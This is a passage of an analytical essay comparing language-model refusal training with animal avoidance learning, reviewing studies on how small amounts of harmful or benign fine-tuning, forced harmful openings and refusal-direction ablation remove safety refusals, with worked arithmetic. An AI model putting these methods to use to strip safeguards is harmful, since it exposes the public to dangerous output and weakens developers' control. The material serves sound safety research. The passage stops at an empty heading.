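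The most useful reply, from a commenter called tailcalled, bases the distinction instead on how much the outcome depends on what the agent does, which tailcalled calls "policy-caused variance". Someone who never comes close to killing anybody gets the same result whatever they choose, so there is nothing to reinforce. A positive value can fail to be reinforced for the same reason. A person who always carries a juice dispenser has no need to get better at finding juice, and a person in a desert without any juice cannot learn to find it.

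Another commenter compared seeking juice with avoiding moldy food. Avoiding mold can take several steps, such as throwing out old food and shopping for fresh ingredients, so learning a prohibition might also spread to earlier steps. The commenter then suggested that the difference may instead be that people soon master avoiding mold, which leaves little to reinforce, while they can keep getting better at finding juice.

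Another objection was that adding the same amount to the reward for every action leaves the better action better, so it shouldn't matter whether training rewards one or punishes the other. One reply was that this holds for an agent that has already found the best policy, but an agent that is still learning may generalize differently from a reward for approaching something than from a punishment for approaching it. That may be right for people. In a method that compares each score with the group's average, however, a constant added to all the scores cancels out, so the sign of the score cannot be what makes a refusal fragile.

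Turner's argument also needs a setting in which one action leads to the next situation. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setup as a single step, in which the model answers a request and the answer is scored. The answer has no influence on the next request. Training in that setup cannot extend helpfulness back to earlier actions any more than it can extend refusal, so Turner's contrast would appear only in longer tasks, where a model takes many actions before it is scored.

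Later training also reinforces helpfulness but rarely refusal, because most of it consists of requests that the model should answer. This may be part of why even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

Turner's prediction conflicts less with the evidence from animals than it seems to. A disposition that is never tested is neither reinforced nor corrected, so it would last if left alone but be easy to change. The mathematics of the updates leads to the same conclusion.

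### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real model. Suppose that a model can respond to a certain request in only two ways, by complying or by refusing, and that it complies with probability p. Training adjusts one number, the log-odds of complying, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). On-policy reinforcement learning changes this number in proportion to the policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the average score fastest. Its expected value is

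p × (1 − p) × (score for complying − score for refusing)

The product p × (1 − p) is the variance of a choice between two options, so this is tailcalled's point in a formula. When the model nearly always does the same thing, the scores have almost nothing to act on. Supervised fine-tuning does not wait for the model to act. One demonstration of compliance pushes the same number by

1 − p

Now let p be 0.001, so that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000.

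| What the developers do | Push toward complying |
|---|---|
| Keep the penalty (refusing earns 1, complying earns 0) | −0.000999 |
| Stop the penalty (both earn the same) | 0 |
| Reward compliance (complying earns 1, refusing earns 0) | +0.000999 |
| Show one demonstration of compliance | +0.999 |

If the penalty stops and the model earns the same score for complying as for refusing, the expected push is zero and the refusal stays. This looks like the dog's continued jumping, but the explanation is partly different, because the dog would learn something if it stayed on the floor, while the model would learn nothing even if it complied half the time. Any behavior would persist under equal scores, including one the model had learned from praise. To test whether refusals persist the way avoidance does, developers would have to score complying above refusing, just as staying put saves the dog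 the effort of a jump.

Keeping the penalty also does almost nothing. The push toward refusal would be 0.25 at even odds, but it is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001. The penalty has less effect as training proceeds because the model produces fewer of the answers it applies to. Long practice can turn a rat's avoidance into a habit, but in this example a thousand more refusals that earn the usual score would leave the model almost unchanged.

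Even when compliance earns 1 and refusal earns 0, a demonstration still pushes the model 1,000 times as hard as training on the scores does. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived the general form of this ratio in *On the Generalization of SFT*. The update from a demonstration equals a policy-gradient update that rewards only the demonstrated answer, multiplied by one over the probability that the model gives to that answer. Here the multiplier is 1 / 0.001, or 1,000. *GFT* (2026) contains the same derivation and describes imitation as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward. The multiplier is why demonstrations reverse a near-certain behavior so quickly, but Wu and colleagues regard it as a defect because it makes updates unstable and encourages a model to fit rare examples too closely.

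The advantage of demonstration shrinks during training, because training by reward speeds up as compliance becomes more common. With the same small step size for both methods, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 8 units of training by demonstration and about 1,013 by reward, or about 130 times as many.

These figures describe the average push, but a training run draws only a limited number of answers to each request. With eight answers, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 percent. In the other 99.2 percent of cases, all eight are refusals with the same score. Each score equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that request.

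Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a model's likely answers to a request all earn nearly the same score, the expected policy gradient for that request is close to zero, even when a much better answer exists. They mention that this causes trouble for attempts to "reverse an existing behavior of the model". For a simplified kind of model, they also showed that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least in proportion to one over the variance of the score, while the time supervised learning needs grows only with the logarithm of one over the score's standard deviation. The 1,013 and 8 units above follow the same pattern.

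Razin and colleagues tested whether the problem came only from unlucky sampling by building small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact average over all possible answers. They first trained networks to spread their guesses over several labels for each example, then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning could not reach a high score in a reasonable time, but supervised learning reached one quickly.

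On a task of answering questions about stories, a short supervised phase with 1 percent of the examples was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the score it reached after full supervised training. Raising the learning rate or making the model's answers more random did not help. The short supervised phase closely resembles response prevention, which also needed only to start the correction in the simulation by Moutoussis and colleagues. The language models were small and the task had nothing to do with refusal, but in both cases the obstacle was that the learner almost never tried the better response.

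The example weakens the objection that refusals are too easy to remove. The push from a demonstration depends on how improbable compliance is at that moment, not on how the model learned to refuse. A refusal learned from harsh penalties and one copied from 20 stock sentences would receive the same initial push if compliance were equally improbable. If one lasts longer than the other, the difference must lie in the rest of the network, which a single adjustable number cannot represent.

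### Requests share weights

The example treats one request as though the model had a separate setting for it. Razin and colleagues make a similar assumption when they compare training times, since they use inputs that do not interact. In a real network, all requests pass through the same weights, so an update for one changes the responses to others.

Neuwinger and colleagues observed this with refusals. They trained Apertus on safety examples in 44 languages, then tested it in those and 16 others. The share of translated harmful requests that it answered unsafely fell from 10.2 to 1.1 percent in the 44 languages and from 11.0 to 2.3 percent in the other 16.

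Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 138 such runs, 84 of which raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points.

A refusal may therefore change even if the push for that request is zero. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about killing a process 999 times out of 1,000 but answers a milder version a third of the time. If developers reward those answers, as they do in reinforcement learning against over-refusal, the updates may also make the model more willing to answer the original question, even if it has not yet answered it. An animal can unlearn a false fear by staying a little longer in the feared situation each time. A model might unlearn a mistaken refusal through similar requests, provided that it refuses some of them less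 consistently than others.

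## How little fine-tuning undoes refusal, and why so little?

The standard demonstration that a little fine-tuning removes refusals is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). For less than 20 cents, they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then gave it 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the responses were. The share of responses with the worst rating rose from 1.8 percent before the training to 88.8 percent after it. Training on a hundred examples instead of ten raised the share only slightly further, to 91.8 percent.

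Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model was slightly more resistant. Its share of harmful responses rose from 0.3 to 50.0 percent after only five updates on ten examples, and to 80.3 percent after training on fifty examples. The companies had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusal, though by less. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary requests with helpful answers, its share of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Llama 2's share rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent.

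### Newer models

Later models are not much harder to change. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The original models refused 91 to 100 percent of harmful test requests. After 100 examples, they refused 0 to 6 percent, and a separate safety classifier labeled 84 to 98 percent of their answers unsafe. The number of examples needed to break down refusal varied by model.

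The team scored refusal and safety separately because they don't always coincide. Across some 91,000 responses to harmful requests, the two scores disagreed in about 9,700 cases. In 92 percent of those, the model had not openly refused but the classifier still rated its response safe. A refusal rate can therefore fall because the model has shifted toward deflection or cautious partial answers.

Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to have a similar effect. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used plain fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples as a baseline. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96 to 72 percent, but unsafe answers rose only from 5.6 to 11.5 percent, so the judge must have considered many of the answers that replaced refusals safe. In Qwen2.5 32B, refusals fell from 95 to 79 percent and unsafe answers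 rose from 0 to 23.5 percent. A form of harmless training that the researchers designed to disrupt refusal did far more damage.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 3,000 harmless examples weakened refusal by a similar amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that models answered unsafely before and after fine-tuning on harmless examples. The teams used different tests and training settings, so only rows from the same source can be compared.

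| Source | Model | Harmless examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3,000 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 3,000 | 2.1 | 12.7 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 1,000 | 4.0 | 32.7 |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 1,000 | 0.2 | 21.2 |

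Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples can remove nearly all of a model's refusals, while fine-tuning on a thousand or more harmless ones usually leaves most of them in place. An explanation of why refusal is fragile should account for both results.

### The opening of the answer

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. The probability of each token (a word or part of a word) depends on all the tokens before it. An answer that opens with an apology will therefore probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with the first step of a procedure, with the second step.

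Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they compared chat models with the base models underneath them, one token at a time, using KL divergence. This is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability the chat model gives to x as the next token, Q(x) is the probability the base model gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

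In a made-up example, an answer can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with something else. If the base model gives the refusal a probability of 10 percent and the chat model gives it 99 percent, the divergence is about 2.2. If the base model gives some later token 50 percent and the chat model gives it 55 percent, the divergence there is only 0.005.

The researchers took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by another model, and measured how far the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's at each position in the answer. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The chat model was very unlikely to start such an answer, but after the first few tokens it predicted the rest much as the base model did. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models went on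 to produce harmful content for more than half of the requests, up from almost none.

They also tried the reverse, making base models open with a refusal. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests with no set opening, but to only 2.1 percent when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the figure fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A base model has learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can achieve a great deal just by making the opening more likely. Consistent with this, Llama 2's chat model began 96.1 percent of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

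Later models show a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues found high divergence in the early tokens for versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, on harmless as well as harmful text. This shallowness seems to be a general feature of how post-training changes a model, so it cannot by itself show that refusal is an unusually weak habit.

Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a reason for this pattern that resembles an explanation from research on avoidance. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing, so a model that imitates them learns nothing about what to do once a harmful answer is under way. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so those parts aren't penalized. Refusing keeps the model from experience that would teach it more, as jumping does for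 the dog.

But the dog was shocked before it learned to jump, so if it has to stay on the floor, it still has its fear to get over. The model, by contrast, learned to write ordinary continuations long before it learned to refuse. Once it is past the opening of its reply, it may have no learned caution left to extinguish, only the behavior it learned in pretraining. This difference from avoidance helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so quickly.

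The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The example answers differed most from the model's own predictions in the first few tokens, so those tokens produced the largest updates, and the model's predictions changed most there. In the earlier calculation with a single adjustable number, a demonstration likewise produced the largest update when it contradicted what the model was most sure of.

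The fine-tuning was repeated with a strong limit on how far the probabilities of the first five tokens could move. The rate of harmful answers was then only 4.6 percent in Llama 2, compared with 88.9 percent under ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.9 percent in Gemma, compared with 81.6 percent. This is better evidence that the opening matters than the divergence measurements are, because it shows that preventing the change in the opening prevents most of the loss of refusal.

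### Elasticity and rebound

Another explanation is based on the amount of text a model saw in pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behavior it had after pretraining.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A good compressor gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. Under an ideal code, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text minimizes this code length, so a model that predicts its training data well could compress it well.

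A model has a limited number of weights and cannot compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress an enormous collection of pretraining text and a small collection of safety examples, it saves the most space overall by devoting most of its capacity to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that puts its resources into the big city before the villages.

Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on a little new data. Its fit to both older collections gets worse, but according to their theorem the damage to each is inversely proportional to that collection's size. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them applies the same force to both, but the weak spring stretches much more than the stiff one.

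The theorem assumes that the model compresses all its training data at once. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, and the most recent one has an advantage that the theorem doesn't account for. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption its main limitation. Their experiments therefore matter more than the theorem's exact ratio.

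In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models, saved three snapshots of each during training, and collected each snapshot's answers to new requests. They then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment. The training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the answers it is learning, was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons.

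Going back was therefore easier than going forward, but often only slightly. With safety data, the smallest gap was between a loss of 0.2320 going back and 0.2327 going forward, and the largest was between 0.2277 and 0.2709. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that something was pulling the model back.

The experiments on rebound are more informative. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster under a small amount of unsafe training and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. After the initial drop, the decline slowed and leveled off. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

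Extended practice has nearly the opposite effect on a rat, making it more likely to avoid out of habit. If repetition entrenched refusal, more safe examples should have slowed the decline.

Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory predicts. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, the larger Llama and Gemma models also lost more safety than the smaller ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two Llama models belong to different releases and the training settings may have differed.

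Bach and colleagues tested this more directly. They calculated how large an update each harmless example would cause, then trained separate copies of a model on the examples with the largest updates and on those with middling ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe answers rose to 18.4 percent with the large-update examples, compared with 5.8 percent with the middling ones. The model trained on large-update examples was also closer to the base model (a divergence of 0.14 versus 0.18) and further from the original chat model (0.25 versus 0.17). Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

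*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives rebound from the way supervised fine-tuning works, without relying on the size of the pretraining data. Each update raises the score of the token in the example and lowers the scores of all tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable tokens therefore lose the most, unless they are also common in the examples. If nearly all of a model's refusals begin the same way, this loss falls on a single opening.

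In the simplest version of their theory, with refusal as the safe behavior, the pull on a model is

(1 − r) × C(other answers) − r × C(refusals)

where r is the probability of refusing and a negative result means a pull away from refusal. C measures how concentrated the model's choices are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the tokens that it might use, so it equals 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

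A model might refuse 90 percent of the time, with a concentration of 0.1 among its other answers. If all its refusals begin with the same token, the pull is 0.01 − 0.9, or −0.89. If they are spread evenly over ten opening tokens, the pull is 0.01 − 0.09, or −0.08. The pull away from refusal is therefore about 11 times as strong when all refusals begin with the same token.

Huang and colleagues tested this idea with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. This happened with both unsafe data and harmless general data. The forces in the theory are too complicated to measure in a real language model, so these results fit the explanation but don't directly confirm it.

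Rebound also works in the other direction. The researchers trained models on bad advice until they misbehaved in other ways too, then on harmless answers, and the misbehavior fell sharply within a few updates. They also found that the longer models had originally trained on a behavior, the faster they relearned it, which a simple pull toward pretraining does not explain.

Both teams taught the safe behavior by imitation. Their experiments show that a behavior learned from examples can reverse quickly, but not whether one learned from low scores would do the same.

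### Where in the network the damage falls

A model might stop refusing because it no longer recognizes harmful requests, or because it still recognizes them but no longer acts on that recognition. To examine this, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original models' activations. They then applied it to the models they had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

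The classifier still distinguished harmful from harmless requests quite well. Given one of each at random, it scored the harmful one higher between 75 and 99.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, the layer and the training run, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the scores had shifted so much that the old cutoff between harmful and harmless was often useless.

This is weaker evidence of surviving caution than it may seem, because base models with no safety training separated the same requests almost as well. The ability to distinguish them comes largely from pretraining, and even a classifier based only on the words in the request scored about 84 percent. The fine-tuning disrupted the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

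A network processes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the activations from the layer below. To find out where that connection broke, the researchers ran an original model and its fine-tuned copy on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the copy's activations with the original's and let the copy's remaining layers continue from there. Replacing activations in the lower layers did little, but at a certain depth refusal returned quite abruptly. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened around the middle of its 32 layers. The copy's upper layers could still produce a refusal if they received the right input.

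Protecting the lower half of the network did not preserve refusal in any of the six models Lee and colleagues tested. In Llama, they kept the lowest 18 layers fixed and repeated the fine-tuning. After 100 harmful examples, the model refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. The depth at which the original activations restored refusal had moved from about layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

The damage thus has no fixed location. Training produced the same change in behavior another way, which suggests that many different small changes to a network will break the path from recognition to refusal. But with only five or ten harmful examples, protecting the lower layers preserved Llama's refusals. In the fine-tuned models overall, it also reduced the share of answers the classifier judged unsafe, even where open refusals had vanished. About two thirds of the safe answers without an open refusal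 contained a legal or ethical warning.

Short fine-tuning runs also changed the weights in a simple way. Lee and colleagues split the change into mathematical components, and removing just the two largest restored refusal rates of 76 to 100 percent in four models. This repair worked much less well in Llama after longer training. So a brief run can leave most of the machinery for refusing intact, and further training in compliance damages more of it.

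### Compliant examples as response prevention

Training a model on harmful answers resembles response prevention, which can quickly end even long-lasting avoidance. We therefore learn little about how long refusals would have lasted without this training from the fact that a few compliant examples can remove them.

The fine-tuned model also gets much more help than the animal. Fine-tuning supplies the new behavior word for word, while a dog that has to stay on the floor isn't shown what to do instead. We should therefore expect fine-tuning to be faster.

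Other trained behaviors reverse just as quickly as refusal. Ji and colleagues saw this with a tendency to write positive film reviews, and Huang and colleagues saw it with trained misbehavior. If behaviors trained without penalties are just as easy to reverse, the ease of reversing refusal cannot show that penalties have an especially weak lasting effect.

The easy removal of refusals does rule out one strong form of the comparison, in which safety training makes these models' refusals hard to remove deliberately. Llama 2's developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as imitation, and six fine-tuning updates still undid most of the result.

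### Erosion by harmless data

Harmless fine-tuning is a better test of persistence, because the safety training has stopped, the model keeps learning, and none of the new examples shows it complying with a harmful request. If refusals were as entrenched as the dog's jumping, they should survive this almost unchanged, just as we would expect a dog to keep jumping at the signal after a week of learning to fetch.

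Many models lose refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, which is stronger evidence against likening refusal to persistent avoidance than anything that happens after training on harmful answers. The loss is usually partial, and its size depends on the model and the data. Llama 3.1 8B kept about three quarters of its refusals in Guo and colleagues' test. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, harmless training on three tasks raised Gemma's share of harmful answers from 1.8 percent to no more than 2.9 percent. On one of the same tasks, Llama 2's share rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent.

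Harmless training data also favors openings that are not refusals, because every example shows the model answering a request. When Llama 2 was trained on harmless data, limiting changes to the first five tokens of its responses kept its share of harmful answers at 3.2 percent instead of 23.4, while its performance on the new task was almost as good. Much of the weakening of refusal in that case must have come from changes to the opening.

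The harmless examples that weakened refusal most in Bach and colleagues' experiments were often tasks with very short answers, such as sorting items into categories. Chat models tend to answer at length, so these examples differed from the model's usual style. Refusal may partly depend on that style, in which case training a model out of sounding like a chat assistant would also weaken its refusals. If so, the loss of refusal partly resembles the way an animal's behavior can change in new surroundings without the animal learning anything new about the shock.

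### Interference between shared weights

A defender of the comparison can reply that harmless training removes refusals by accident. Everything a model learns shares the same weights, so learning one task can damage another, unrelated one. Researchers call this interference, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Animals may suffer from it much less, since even extinction seems to leave most of the old learning in place. On this view, the loss of refusals shows that neural networks are poor at keeping what they have learned, whether or not they learned it from penalties.

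Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning weakens other learned behaviour as well as refusal. Bach and colleagues trained models on four harmless tasks in a row and tracked both safety and performance on the earlier tasks. After Qwen3 4B had trained on medical questions, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 32.5 percentage points. People wouldn't usually conclude from such a drop that the model's tendency to answer correctly had been superficial, so the loss of refusals after fine-tuning needn't show that refusal was superficial either.

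But Llama 3.1 8B, put through the same sequence, forgot almost nothing of the earlier tasks on average. Its share of unsafe answers still averaged 44.2 percent over the four stages. General forgetting cannot fully explain this, since refusal weakened far more than the skills the model had just learned.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, argue that generic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of refusal because the damage is more specific. They identified a small set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that are associated with refusal, and tracked them while training the model on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated these directions less and less, the directions themselves shifted, and a growing part of each update fell along them.

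That measurement used harmful examples, which can be expected to affect refusal directly, so it provides little evidence about why harmless data has a similar effect. Even very specific damage can be interference if the new task happens to need the same directions. A weaker version of the reply therefore still holds. Refusal seems unusually vulnerable to interference, perhaps because so much of it depends on the first few tokens, which nearly every other kind of training also changes.

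Interference can explain why a refusal disappears, but the refusal has still failed to persist. If developers stop the safety training and keep teaching a model other things, some of its refusals will probably fade, whatever the cause. That contradicts the prediction that refusals should outlast the penalties that produced them, but it does not show that penalties have less lasting effects than other kinds of training. To test this, researchers would need to teach the same refusals to matched models, using penalties in one and only imitation in the other, and then give both the same harmless training.

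## What does removing a single activation direction show?

Directional ablation sets one component of a model's activations to zero while the model is running, and the model mostly stops refusing. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't train the model to do something else. The ease of this removal accounts for much of the objection's appeal, since a behavior that one simple operation can switch off does not look entrenched.

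### Finding and removing the direction

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by averaging these lists over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting arrow points from a typical harmless request toward a typical harmful one.

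The arithmetic is easier to follow in a made-up model with only two numbers. Suppose that harmful requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1. Call this arrow r. Directional ablation replaces any list x with

x − (x · r) r

where x · r is the component of x along the refusal direction. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results.

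A harmful request with the list (5, 5) has a component of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8, or 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). A harmless request with the list (2, 1) has a component of 2, and ablation also turns it into (0.8, −0.6). The rest of this tiny network would then process the two requests identically. In a real model, the requests would still differ in thousands of other ways, so the model can write an answer that fits the request.

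The opposite intervention adds the difference to the list for a harmless request. The result is (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), the same list that the harmful request produced.

Ablation is a simple operation, but Arditi and colleagues applied it to every token at two points in every layer, so that no layer could restore the removed component. For 500 tokens in a 32-layer model, that comes to 32,000 subtractions.

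### What happened in 13 models

The 13 chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. However, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds that ablation often turns an open refusal into a deflection instead.

Adding the direction caused refusals in a test on 100 harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B listed three physical benefits of yoga when asked, but after the researchers added the direction, it refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

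Ablating the direction stopped the models from refusing but left most of their other abilities intact, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. Adding the same direction produced refusals where there had been none. Together, these results make a good case that the direction controls refusal in particular.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and the yoga answer fits that suggestion, since the model gave danger as its reason. If the direction represents danger, ablating it is like plugging the dog's ears so that it cannot hear the warning signal, whereas if it represents the decision to refuse, ablation is more like tying the dog's legs. In either case the dog would stop jumping at once, however persistent its habit was.

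Some evidence favors the first reading. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied how refusal relates to a model's broader ability to judge right and wrong. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model, refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal that the request was harmful. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25 percent to zero, while the model's score for moral judgment barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75). This is a modest test of ablation because the model refused so few requests to begin with. The pattern also differed in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content.

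### The same change in different contexts

The effect of ablation depends on the text around the request. Arditi and colleagues tested models on 159 harmful requests, once with each model's default system prompt and once without it. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, usually to tell the model how to behave. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer after the researchers removed the refusal direction.

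| Model | With default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models but protected the Llama 2 models a great deal. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, whereas Qwen's is minimal, which may explain part of the difference. Further analysis suggested that the two families may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

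These figures complicate the claim that one direction controls refusal. With its usual system prompt, Llama 2 7B still gave no harmful answer to more than three quarters of the requests after the direction was removed. Something else in the model must have kept it from complying, and the system prompt evidently helped trigger it.

Ablation also affects refusal differently in conversation and in tool use, where a model acts by calling other software. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two by ablating the refusal direction at increasing strengths. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, refusal in tool use broke down first. Conversational refusal often survived the strongest usable ablation.

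This is only superficially like renewal, in which an extinguished fear returns in a new place. Renewal happens after an animal has learned that a signal is safe, and an ablated model has learned nothing like that in either context.

### Is it really one direction?

Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof. They showed that a direction with these effects exists, but not that it is the only or best one. Later researchers have found others, and they disagree about how much these additional directions matter.

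Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The categories covered both harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes, and harmless ones, such as questions too incomplete to answer or requests that treat the model as a person with a body.

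Joad and colleagues compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. The similarities in Gemma 2 9B were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, though a few pairs were close to right angles. Joad and colleagues call the directions distinct, which is fair, but the directions also have a lot in common, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always near right angles. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson puts the similarity expected by chance at 0.012.

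Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma, each one raised refusal to 92–100 percent on requests the model should refuse and 93–100 percent on harmless ones. The style of the refusals differed. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and several produced warnings about safety or the law.

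Ablation showed more of a difference between the categories. Ablating the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests in the categories unrelated to harm. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect, turning between 69.5 and 87.1 percent of refusals into non-refusals, depending on the model.

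The mixture may have done better because the average of the directions captures what the categories share. If all 11 directions had a length of 1 and every pair had a similarity of 0.5, ablating one would remove only a quarter (0.5²) of a push along any other. The average of the 11 would have a similarity of about 0.74 with each, so ablating it would remove about 55 percent of a push along any of them.

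On a pooled set of requests in the study, ablating the safety direction reversed only 1.8 to 14.1 percent of refusals. Even allowing for the different requests, this is hard to reconcile with the other test, where safety refusals nearly disappeared. The evidence for a shared component is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how it is divided among the categories.

Joad and colleagues also analyzed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to express each list of numbers as a sum of a few interpretable features. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal shared, and many others specific to one style or subject. They concluded that a model has a fairly rich internal structure for refusing, but that adding a direction acts on it as a single control.

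In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) describe a different complication. They used a computer search, rather than averaging activations, to find directions that stop refusals when ablated and cause them when added. The search found families of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions with no negative weights. For example, if the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (3, 4) but not (3, −4).

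They also showed that directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily independent. Ablating one can change how strongly later layers express another, because a network does more than add up its inputs. Under a stricter test that accounts for this, they still found several independent directions that each affect refusal. The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports preliminary evidence of two almost perpendicular directions that control refusal for two categories of harm, but cautions that a difference in geometry does not prove a difference in cause.

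A behavior could depend on many directions and still vanish when someone removes just one, much as an old string of Christmas lights went dark when any one bulb failed. If refusal is similar, finding one direction whose removal stops it does not show that refusal depends on that direction alone.

### Evidence for a single control point

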